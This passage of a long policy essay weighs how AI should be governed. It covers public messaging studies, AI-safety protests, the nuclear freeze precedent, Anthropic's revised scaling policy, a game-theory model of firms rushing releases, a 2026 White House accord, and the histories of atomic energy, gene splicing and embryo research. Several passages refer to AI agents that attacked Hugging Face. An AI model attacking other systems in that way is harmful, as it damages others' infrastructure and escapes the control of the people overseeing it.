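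A test like this always ranks one message first, even if none of the messages would get anyone to sign anything. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and one odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average. In the focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely connected that fear with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain, so the highest-scoring message might lead people to sign up for a class instead of taking political action.

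Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results, but they too measured only what people said they would do.

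Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Reading a few headlines in a survey is much weaker exposure than months of campaigning, so a long campaign could still distract people.

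The studies broadly agree that present harms matter more to people, but they differ on the effect of extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues think that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message, though they acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more concerned, so they did not dismiss it. But people can become more concerned without becoming more willing to act, so both accounts could be right. Extinction may be a poor subject to open with, but raising it later may do little harm.

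The consultancy Engagious reached a similar conclusion from focus groups in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, children and data centres, then discussing the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and raising catastrophe last. Both conservatives and liberals responded well to that order, though focus groups are too small to show how the country would react.

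Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts extinction, object to talking about other issues instead. The book's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* argues that people notice when someone is hiding their real concern. This objection applies to a campaigner who talks about water use while privately thinking it unimportant, but much less to one who mentions every risk, starting with the familiar ones.

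Opinion has also moved since Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly about extinction, the pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. Zvi quotes his figures in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. About 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

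### From saying to doing

Stated willingness only weakly predicts action. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Many of the experiments concerned health habits such as exercise, which a person can start alone, whereas joining a protest depends on somebody organising one nearby.

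Climate researchers have directly tested how messages affect behaviour. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on a trial that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. The users saw randomly chosen adverts inviting them to register interest in a local talk. According to LSE, the adverts used different pictures, and some told people to come while others asked them. Registering interest is a small step, but it is an action rather than a prediction of one. A similar trial for AI would be cheap and more useful to campaigners than another ranking of slogans.

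Turnout is a rougher test of public support. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. A San Francisco march in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, according to Transformer. In November, after the attack on Hugging Face and the rise in public attention, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI to demand a treaty between the United States and China (Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*). The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, so some supporters may have gone elsewhere. Even so, the widespread agreement found in polls has not yet produced large protests.

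### Leicht's objections and the replies

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that a movement needs a fixed demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be defending something unworkable. Its leaders could not easily drop the demand, because members would feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could judge what was working by the number of deaths, but AI safety has no comparable measure.

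Campaigners can reply that a movement does not have to write the law, and that a demand like "Stop until Congress has made rules" goes out of date more slowly than a limit on computing power. But someone would still have to define frontier development, and a crowd cannot easily tell a sound definition from a loophole. Demands also differ between protests. In November, the crowd outside OpenAI wanted a treaty, while protesters outside Anthropic carried signs calling for a ban on self-improving AI systems, according to Africanews' *US* (2026).

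Leicht also expects larger and angrier causes to take over the movement. People who join because they are worried about electricity bills or billionaires may soon outnumber those who joined because of extinction, and they will choose the demands. McCoy answers that AI safety cannot match the industry's money and influence without such allies. Extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so sharing a platform with other causes may be the only way to get it heard.

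Trippenbach and colleagues take a position between the two. They agree with Leicht that a movement focused narrowly on catastrophe would probably fail, but they think campaigns about children and jobs could win measures that also reduce larger risks. Anger over chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. They concede that it might lead only to age limits. A campaign could make that outcome less likely by asking for testing and audits from the start, but this requires somebody in the campaign who cares about getting more than age limits.

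As an alternative, Leicht proposes narrow groups that each speak for real constituents, such as artists on copyright or workers on jobs. He admires Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. His proposal is closer to McCoy's coalition than their argument suggests. The main difference is that Leicht wants the groups to stay separate and keep their distance from AI safety donors.

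His reason is the risk of being accused of astroturfing, or paying to create the appearance of grassroots support. A senator who hears from 5,000 activists treats them mainly as a sign of wider public opinion, since she doesn't much need their votes. They are a poor sign of it if donors paid to assemble them. Leicht thinks the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 partly because the opposition looked spontaneous.

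Protos has since made this accusation. Its article *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week, named no donors on its public pages, and shared a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Protos covers cryptocurrency and is openly hostile to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Paying organisers is weak evidence for the accusation, since trade unions do it too, but not naming donors is a fair criticism of a group that objects to a few rich people deciding everyone's future.

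The accusation may also matter less now than when Leicht was writing, because politicians no longer have to infer the public mood from activists. According to AP, a September AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and no campaign group chose the respondents. But a poll doesn't show how many of those people will vote on the issue, so a senator may still look at who turns up.

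Leicht's last worry is guilt by association. After somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, and its rules already forbade illegal activity. In an earlier, smaller embarrassment, the Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, over a remark about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the wording.

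Research on milder disruption is more encouraging for activists. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Boiled Frogs, describes an experiment in which 2,573 British adults each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests, while 649 others read none. Those who read an article came to consider the environment more important. Social Change Lab's Cathy Rogers told Transformer that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular but helped moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but doubts that it could when both have the same donors. Neither piece of research provides much evidence about the effects of firebombs.

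### What the nuclear freeze changed

Irreplaceable's chosen precedent, the nuclear freeze movement, is also disputed. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an extract from a book that calls for a similar movement for AI, treats the freeze movement as a remarkable success.

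In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She kept the proposal simple because she thought technical arguments about individual weapons bored the public. That November, 59% of voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts voted for this freeze, although the same districts chose Ronald Reagan for president. Later ballots on the freeze covered about a third of the American electorate, and it passed almost everywhere. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched for it in New York.

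The movement did not win a freeze. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 the following May, but the resolution was symbolic, and the Senate set aside a similar measure that autumn. Later in May 1983 the House also voted to fund tests of the new MX missile, and many members evidently supported both the freeze and the tests.

Every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed the nuclear freeze in 1984, and the party's nominee, Walter Mondale, then lost 49 states. Randy Kehler, who had helped put the freeze on the Massachusetts ballot, came to regret the alliance with politicians who had signed on mainly because they disliked Reagan. The freeze had become a Democratic cause, although voters from both parties supported it at first. Democratic support helped it pass the House, but also tied its prospects to an election about many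 other issues.

The freeze movement's effect on Reagan is harder to judge. In April 1982 he said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. Months later he was calling the movement a Soviet plot, though the FBI and CIA found no evidence of one. Polls still put support for a mutual freeze at 70% or more, so an accusation far worse than one of astroturfing did not destroy public support. Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, wrote privately that the activists had the administration's attention and that this should stay secret.

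Clark's note is good evidence that the movement worried the White House. It does not show that the movement caused the arms treaties that followed, which also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The historian Henry Maar, whose book *Freeze!* is The Nation's source, credits both Reagan and Gorbachev but thinks public pressure made the peace possible. Critics answer that a freeze in 1982 would have left Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe and prevented NATO from deploying its own. NATO did deploy them from late 1983, and the 1987 treaty removed both sides' missiles. The movement may have pushed Reagan towards negotiation, and he may have got better terms because it had lost in Congress.

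Nuclear war was also easier to picture than the dangers of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that in 1983 people knew the photographs of Hiroshima, and many millions had lived through the bombing of cities. That November, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. In a Gallup survey days later, 24% named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, almost four times as many as in July. AI campaigners can point to the attack on Hugging Face, but it killed nobody.

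Forsberg's proposal covered both superpowers, which were roughly equal in strength, and satellites could count much of what each had built. An American halt to frontier AI would bind only the United States, and Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. The protesters who wanted a treaty with China demanded something closer to Forsberg's proposal, but neither Congress nor the companies can grant it alone. Such a treaty would also require a way to detect secret training runs, which are much harder to see from orbit than missile silos.

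## The case for rules set by developers and private auditors

Irreplaceable's timetable would bring binding federal rules by 2030. A developer can adopt a rule within a week for testing its next model, without approval from Congress. People who would leave the rules to developers think this speed matters a great deal, because a law written for today's models may not fit the ones on sale when it takes effect.

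They also argue that developers know their systems best. The engineers who trained a model can examine its training data and internal workings and see how millions of people use it, while an outside agency mostly sees what the company gives it.

Developers also have selfish reasons to be careful. If a model helped somebody poison a reservoir, its developer would lose customers and victims could sue. Private safety rules have grown out of such interests before. American insurers wanted to pay for fewer electrical fires, so they backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894. Manufacturers still pay for its safety mark.

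Lawsuits deter the worst disasters less effectively because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $1 trillion loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. Liability also depends on courts, so this argument for private rules still relies on a political institution.

### Company frameworks, auditors and regulatory markets

Private rules could take at least three forms. The simplest is a safety framework that a company writes for itself, like the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy named dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and matched them to safeguards the company needed in place before going further. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

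A framework like this does not need a statute, but it may need government help. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that no company can yet protect its models against the most capable state hackers and that such protection will probably require help from national security agencies.

Under the second design, the developer hires an outside auditor to check its safeguards. This gives auditors who want more work a reason to please the client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants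 then polluted less. The auditors were still private firms, but the state regulator had to impose the new arrangement and punish violations.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would buy regulation from one of these firms. One regulator might send inspectors and another install monitoring software, and developers could choose whichever was less burdensome. A regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes would lose its licence.

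Hadfield and Clark accept that the state would still be needed. Officials would have to choose the outcomes, understand the technology well enough to judge the results, and be willing to revoke a regulator's licence. If there were few firms, it would be hard to make the threat of revocation credible. With six developers and three regulators, losing one customer could cost a regulator half its income, so it would be tempted to go easy on its customers. The government could catch a lax regulator of bank lending by looking at who gets loans, but it would have as much trouble measuring a private regulator's success at preventing catastrophes as it would a public AI agency's.

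*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers that met a licensed private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball expects these bodies to need staff from the industry, some of whom may own shares in the companies they check. His remedies include requiring staff to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Only lawmakers or courts can change who may sue whom, so the scheme's main incentive would also have to come from the state.

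### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic turned some of its own required safeguards, including a high standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the industry but did not lower any protection already in place. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list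 of safety goals, which it described as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time the studies ended, the company had more powerful models. Federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic thought it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

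Anthropic argued more broadly that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front, and Anthropic has an interest in believing this because it is competing to stay there. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before having to keep it.

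Developers have a better record of following rules that cost them less. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, as its policy required. It has kept them and described their cost as reasonable. This suggests that a company's own framework can get it to take useful measures at a reasonable cost, but gives little reason to expect the same company to sacrifice its market position.

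People dispute whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider writing in a personal capacity noted that the policy had always allowed for revision, including when rivals did not make similar commitments, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it was more binding. A critic replying on LessWrong said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some outsiders now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. That seems too harsh, given the safeguards Anthropic introduced, but a promise that its maker can revise gives rivals little reason to slow down.

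Anthropic has kept changing its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Defenders of private rules can fairly point out that Congress could never revise rules so fast. But the same freedom lets a company loosen a rule as soon as it begins to constrain the company.

### Two firms deciding whether to wait

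To illustrate the competitive problem, suppose two firms have each finished a model and must decide whether to wait for more safety tests or rush to release it. The invented payoffs below combine each firm's profits with its own losses from accidents, with Firm A's payoff listed first.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Firm A rushes | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

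Each firm gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both rush, so both would prefer that they both wait. But if B waits, A can get 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing too and nothing by waiting. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 3 each.

Now suppose somebody fines each firm 4 for rushing. A firm that rushes alone then gets 4, less than the 6 it gets if both wait. A firm that rushes alongside its rival gets −1, less than the zero it gets if it waits while the rival rushes. Each firm now does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

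A fine of 2.5 would have a less certain effect. A firm that expected its rival to wait would wait too, since rushing would yield only 5.5. But a firm that expected its rival to rush would still rush, because that would yield 0.5 rather than zero. With a fine of about that size, a trusted auditor could lead a firm to wait by assuring it that its rival is waiting. Auditors also make fines more effective by catching more rushed releases. If an inspector catches only one in four, the fine has to be 16 to cost a firm as much on average as a certain fine of 4.

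Repeated dealing might produce the same result without a fine. Suppose that the firms face this choice with every new generation of models, and that each waits until the other rushes and then rushes ever after. Let δ be the value a firm places today on a payoff one generation later, so that δ = 0.5 means the later payoff counts half as much. Waiting is at least as good as rushing if

6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ / (1 − δ)

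The left side, the payoff from restraint, is 6 in every generation. The right side, the payoff from rushing, is 8 once and 3 from then on. The condition holds when δ is at least 0.4. If a firm can rush for two generations before its rival notices, δ has to be at least 0.63. Fast, reliable audits therefore make voluntary restraint easier, even if the auditor cannot punish anybody.

Anthropic has taken a step in this direction with Version 3.0, which includes some commitments that apply only if the company is confident that other relevant developers are following the same rules. But repeated dealing fails if a firm thinks winning one round will put it permanently ahead, because it then has no reason to fear retaliation. It is also harder with six firms than with two, and an agreement among competitors to delay products could break competition law unless the government allowed it.

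American nuclear utilities are an encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded a private institute to inspect and grade one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Yet the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted the institute's criticism for years, and the plant stopped running only when federal regulators ordered it to in 1987. The utilities' customers also could not easily switch to a faster-moving rival, whereas AI companies' customers can.

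Even if the two firms cooperated perfectly, they might agree on a month of tests when the public would want a year, because their payoffs leave out harm to bystanders that they never have to pay for. Scientists have sometimes paused research for the public's sake, as biologists did before their 1975 conference at Asilomar, but they were not competing to sell a product.

### The White House accord

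On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. Each also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the process.

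Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They said only that they would meet to develop standards. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord does not constrain China, the competitor Trump cites when he rejects a slowdown.

Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Breaking it carries no legal penalty, but existing law might make some of its promises enforceable. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when companies broke privacy promises. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, the president can dismiss commissioners who pursue a company against his wishes.

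Shareholders may be a more independent threat. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, they can sue directors who ignore warnings about a central risk. Boeing's directors settled such a case for $237.5 million after the 737 MAX crashes. An AI company's directors would find it harder to claim ignorance once a board committee had received an auditor's written warning. But shareholders sue over losses to their company, so the threat of a lawsuit gives directors little reason to worry about harm to anyone else. A state law that required audits would let public officials act before an accident.

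The government and the companies set their first deadlines on 3 December, more than two months after the signing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. In early December none of these deadlines had passed, so it was too early to tell whether the accord had changed any company's behaviour.

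The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Starting with a voluntary trial is reasonable, since Congress could later write whatever worked into law. But oversight may become more difficult in the meantime. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

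### Whom the public wants to write the rules

Private rules might also fail because people do not accept them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, using a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each person chose one proposal from each of nine hypothetical pairs for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be international or national. This let them measure how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

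The table gives those changes in percentage points. "n.s." marks effects that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Technology firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3 (n.s.) | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0 (n.s.) | −1.6 (n.s.) | +5.4 |
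| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 (n.s.) | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 (n.s.) |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people prefer public authority to self-regulation, but outside China the average preference is slight. In the pooled results, a proposal from technology firms that aimed at safety would beat a government proposal that aimed at innovation by almost ten points. Most people seem to care much more about a rule's purpose than about who writes it, which helps companies whose rules actually make AI safer.

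The preference for government also depended on the setting. It was 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare, but too small to detect for the workplace. It was 4.0 points stronger in the second set of questions than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. This implies that people had almost no preference at first, so many may have formed an opinion only while answering. Left-wing and right-wing respondents differed little, which suggests that the question had not yet become partisan.

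The experiment is most relevant to company frameworks, because the questionnaire described the private option as self-regulation by technology firms. It did not offer respondents a private regulator that the government licensed and could close down, or an auditor that the developer did not pick.

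## What atomic energy, gene splicing, embryo research, ozone and climate show

Participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment chose between imaginary proposals, but governments have written real rules for earlier technologies. Five cases come up repeatedly in arguments about AI: atomic energy, gene splicing, research on human embryos, chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and fossil fuels that warm the climate. For each, it helps to know who decided, how far the parties divided, what governments enacted and how long it lasted.

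### Atomic energy, 1945–46

When the Second World War ended, the US Army controlled the country's atomic laboratories and bomb factories, and Congress had to decide who would take them over. In October 1945, Andrew May in the House and Edwin Johnson in the Senate introduced a bill drafted by War Department lawyers. It would have put all forms of atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. People who broke its secrecy rules could have faced up to ten years in prison, according to the American Physical Society.

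A politician who wanted to follow the most eminent experts would have voted for the May–Johnson bill, which President Truman asked Congress to pass quickly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, testified for it, as did the scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found it acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings.

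Many less famous scientists disagreed. They had spent the war under Army security and did not want officers deciding in peacetime what physicists could study or discuss. May's committee made things worse by at first holding only one day of hearings on the bill. The scientists briefed reporters and lobbied members of Congress, and a law professor, Edward Levi, helped those in Chicago, according to the Nuclear Museum. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how few of them had any political experience, but much of the public was in awe of the people who had built the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists, which now wants independent tests of AI models, grew out of this campaign.

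Truman withdrew his support late in 1945. By then Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator, had persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy and make him its chair. He introduced a rival bill on 20 December. Its first version reflected the views of the bomb project's scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and wanted the armed forces to keep custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive. In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman asked for a law "with utmost speed".

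The scientists won the argument about who would be in charge, but the final act was stricter about secrecy than they had wanted. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, and the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg pushed for a committee of military officers to follow the new commission's work. The act also allowed the death penalty for passing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, a much harsher punishment than the ten years in prison that had alarmed physicists the previous autumn.

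Time reported that after months of work in committee, the Senate debated and passed the bill by voice vote in little more than two hours. The House passed it by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. Party mattered little in the main dispute, since Democrats had sponsored both bills. The Army and its allies opposed most of the bomb project's scientists. The case supports the middle version of the dependence claim, because only Congress could have taken the laboratories away from the Army. It also shows that experts can disagree about who should govern their technology.

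The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly that lasted until 1954, when a Republican Congress voted, by 231 to 154 in the House and 57 to 28 in the Senate, to let private companies build reactors under licence. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and during the 1960s critics increasingly complained that its safety rules were too lax. Congress split the two jobs, and the commission closed in 1975. Civilian control survived these changes, and a civilian department still designs and builds American nuclear weapons, although the armed forces gradually took over custody of the finished ones.

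### Gene splicing, 1974–78

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying, say, a gene from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the signatories. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

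This moratorium is one of the better counterexamples to the middle version, because no legislature, agency or court backed it. But it covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. Most of the scientists it restrained worked in universities, where anyone who broke it risked the contempt of the colleagues who reviewed grant applications.

About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume gene-splicing experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for most American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university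 that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, but they did not bind companies that took no NIH money.

Critics complained that Asilomar had left out the social questions. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, so the scientists discussed little besides laboratory accidents. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. *Dealing With Experts*, published in the radical magazine Science for the People, also pointed to commercial interests, noting that General Electric already held three patents and that Stanford and the University of California had applied for others. Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues argued in 2015 that the habit of treating such technologies mainly as a safety problem began at Asilomar.

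Berg replied that the meeting could agree on containment only because it limited itself to that subject. Most participants knew a good deal about bacteria but had no special authority on redesigning people, which was in any case a distant prospect. Reporters attended, so outsiders could take up whatever the scientists had left out. When Berg and David Baltimore, another 1974 signatory, called for caution over gene editing in 2015, they named openness as the main lesson of the 1970s, according to Gizmodo.

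Berg's reply defends a four-day conference well but is less convincing about the years that followed, because the NIH guidelines covered the same narrow question and no national body took up the wider ones.

Outsiders did intervene in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. In July 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci persuaded the city council to halt such work while a board of residents studied it. According to Cambridge Day, the board had seven members, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had experience of biological research. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It unanimously concluded that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

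Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci still proposed a complete ban when the council met to vote in February 1977. When the ban failed, he voted with the rest of the council for the board's plan. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* applied to private companies as well as universities, which closed the largest gap in the federal guidelines. Several biotechnology companies later set up in the city, and some of their founders said they liked knowing the rules in advance.

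Jurors with no training mastered a technical question well enough for scientists to accept their answer, which counts against the idea that AI is too difficult for ordinary citizens. But the board was asked only whether the research was safe, the same question considered at Asilomar. It also had an easier job than a board on frontier AI would have, because the evidence increasingly favoured the researchers.

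Members of Congress introduced about 16 bills on gene splicing in the late 1970s, and most observers thought that one would pass. Democrats held the presidency and large majorities in both chambers, so Republicans could not have stopped them, but they disagreed with one another. Kennedy's Senate bill let states and cities set stricter rules, while Paul Rogers's House bill would have overridden those rules. In today's terms for AI laws, Kennedy wanted floor preemption at most. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support for Rogers's bill when an amendment softened the override. Another House Democrat, Harley Staggers, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

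Sullivan observed in *Legislative the Laboratories* that the bills were advancing just as some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm were deciding that the work could be done safely. Those scientists lobbied against the strictest provisions, and Kennedy abandoned his bill in the autumn of 1977. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, personally endorsed a simpler 1978 bill, but Congress did not pass it either.

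People disagree about whether the country needed a law. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, complained that politicians and "professional doomsayers" had seized on the issue even though biologists were already taking all possible precautions. Others say the country was lucky that the organisms turned out to be fairly harmless. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 onwards, and they still apply today even though Congress never voted on them. This counts against the strong version of the dependence claim. However, the guidelines became easier to obey almost every year, so there was rarely a strong reason to break them.

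### Embryo research in Britain, 1982–90

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in 1978. The technique also gave scientists human embryos outside the body, and no British law governed their use. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of doctors, scientists, lawyers and others. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on keeping an embryo alive for research.

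The 14-day limit had a biological basis. At around 14 days a groove called the primitive streak appears, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. That doesn't prove that research is acceptable on day 13, and three members of the committee opposed research altogether. But inspectors could check compliance by counting days, and people who disagreed about the moral status of embryos could vote on a definite limit.

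Parliament disliked the proposal at first. In the Commons debate on the report, the Conservative Ian Percival spoke of "widespread unease in the country" and wanted an early curb on research while Parliament made up its mind, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of debates. In a petition recorded in Hansard (1985), the signatories affirmed that a newly fertilised embryo is a living human being and asked for immediate legislation. On the same day, in February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to a bill banning the research. Enoch Powell had introduced the bill without the government's backing, and its opponents used up the time available for it.

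Two medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority. In 1990 the health minister Virginia Bottomley told MPs that she knew of no embryo research in Britain without its approval, according to Hansard. Defenders of private rules can fairly claim this as a success. But the authority was set up just after the Commons had voted by more than three to one to ban embryo research, so researchers had an unusually strong reason to comply.

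They also used the five years to campaign alongside infertile couples and families affected by inherited diseases, arguing that research would lead to treatments. In 1990 Parliament considered a government bill with two versions of one clause, one allowing research under licence and one forbidding it. Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government took no position. Hansard (1990) records the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, saying that the main parties all treated the question as a matter of conscience, so members had a free vote, without instructions from their parties.

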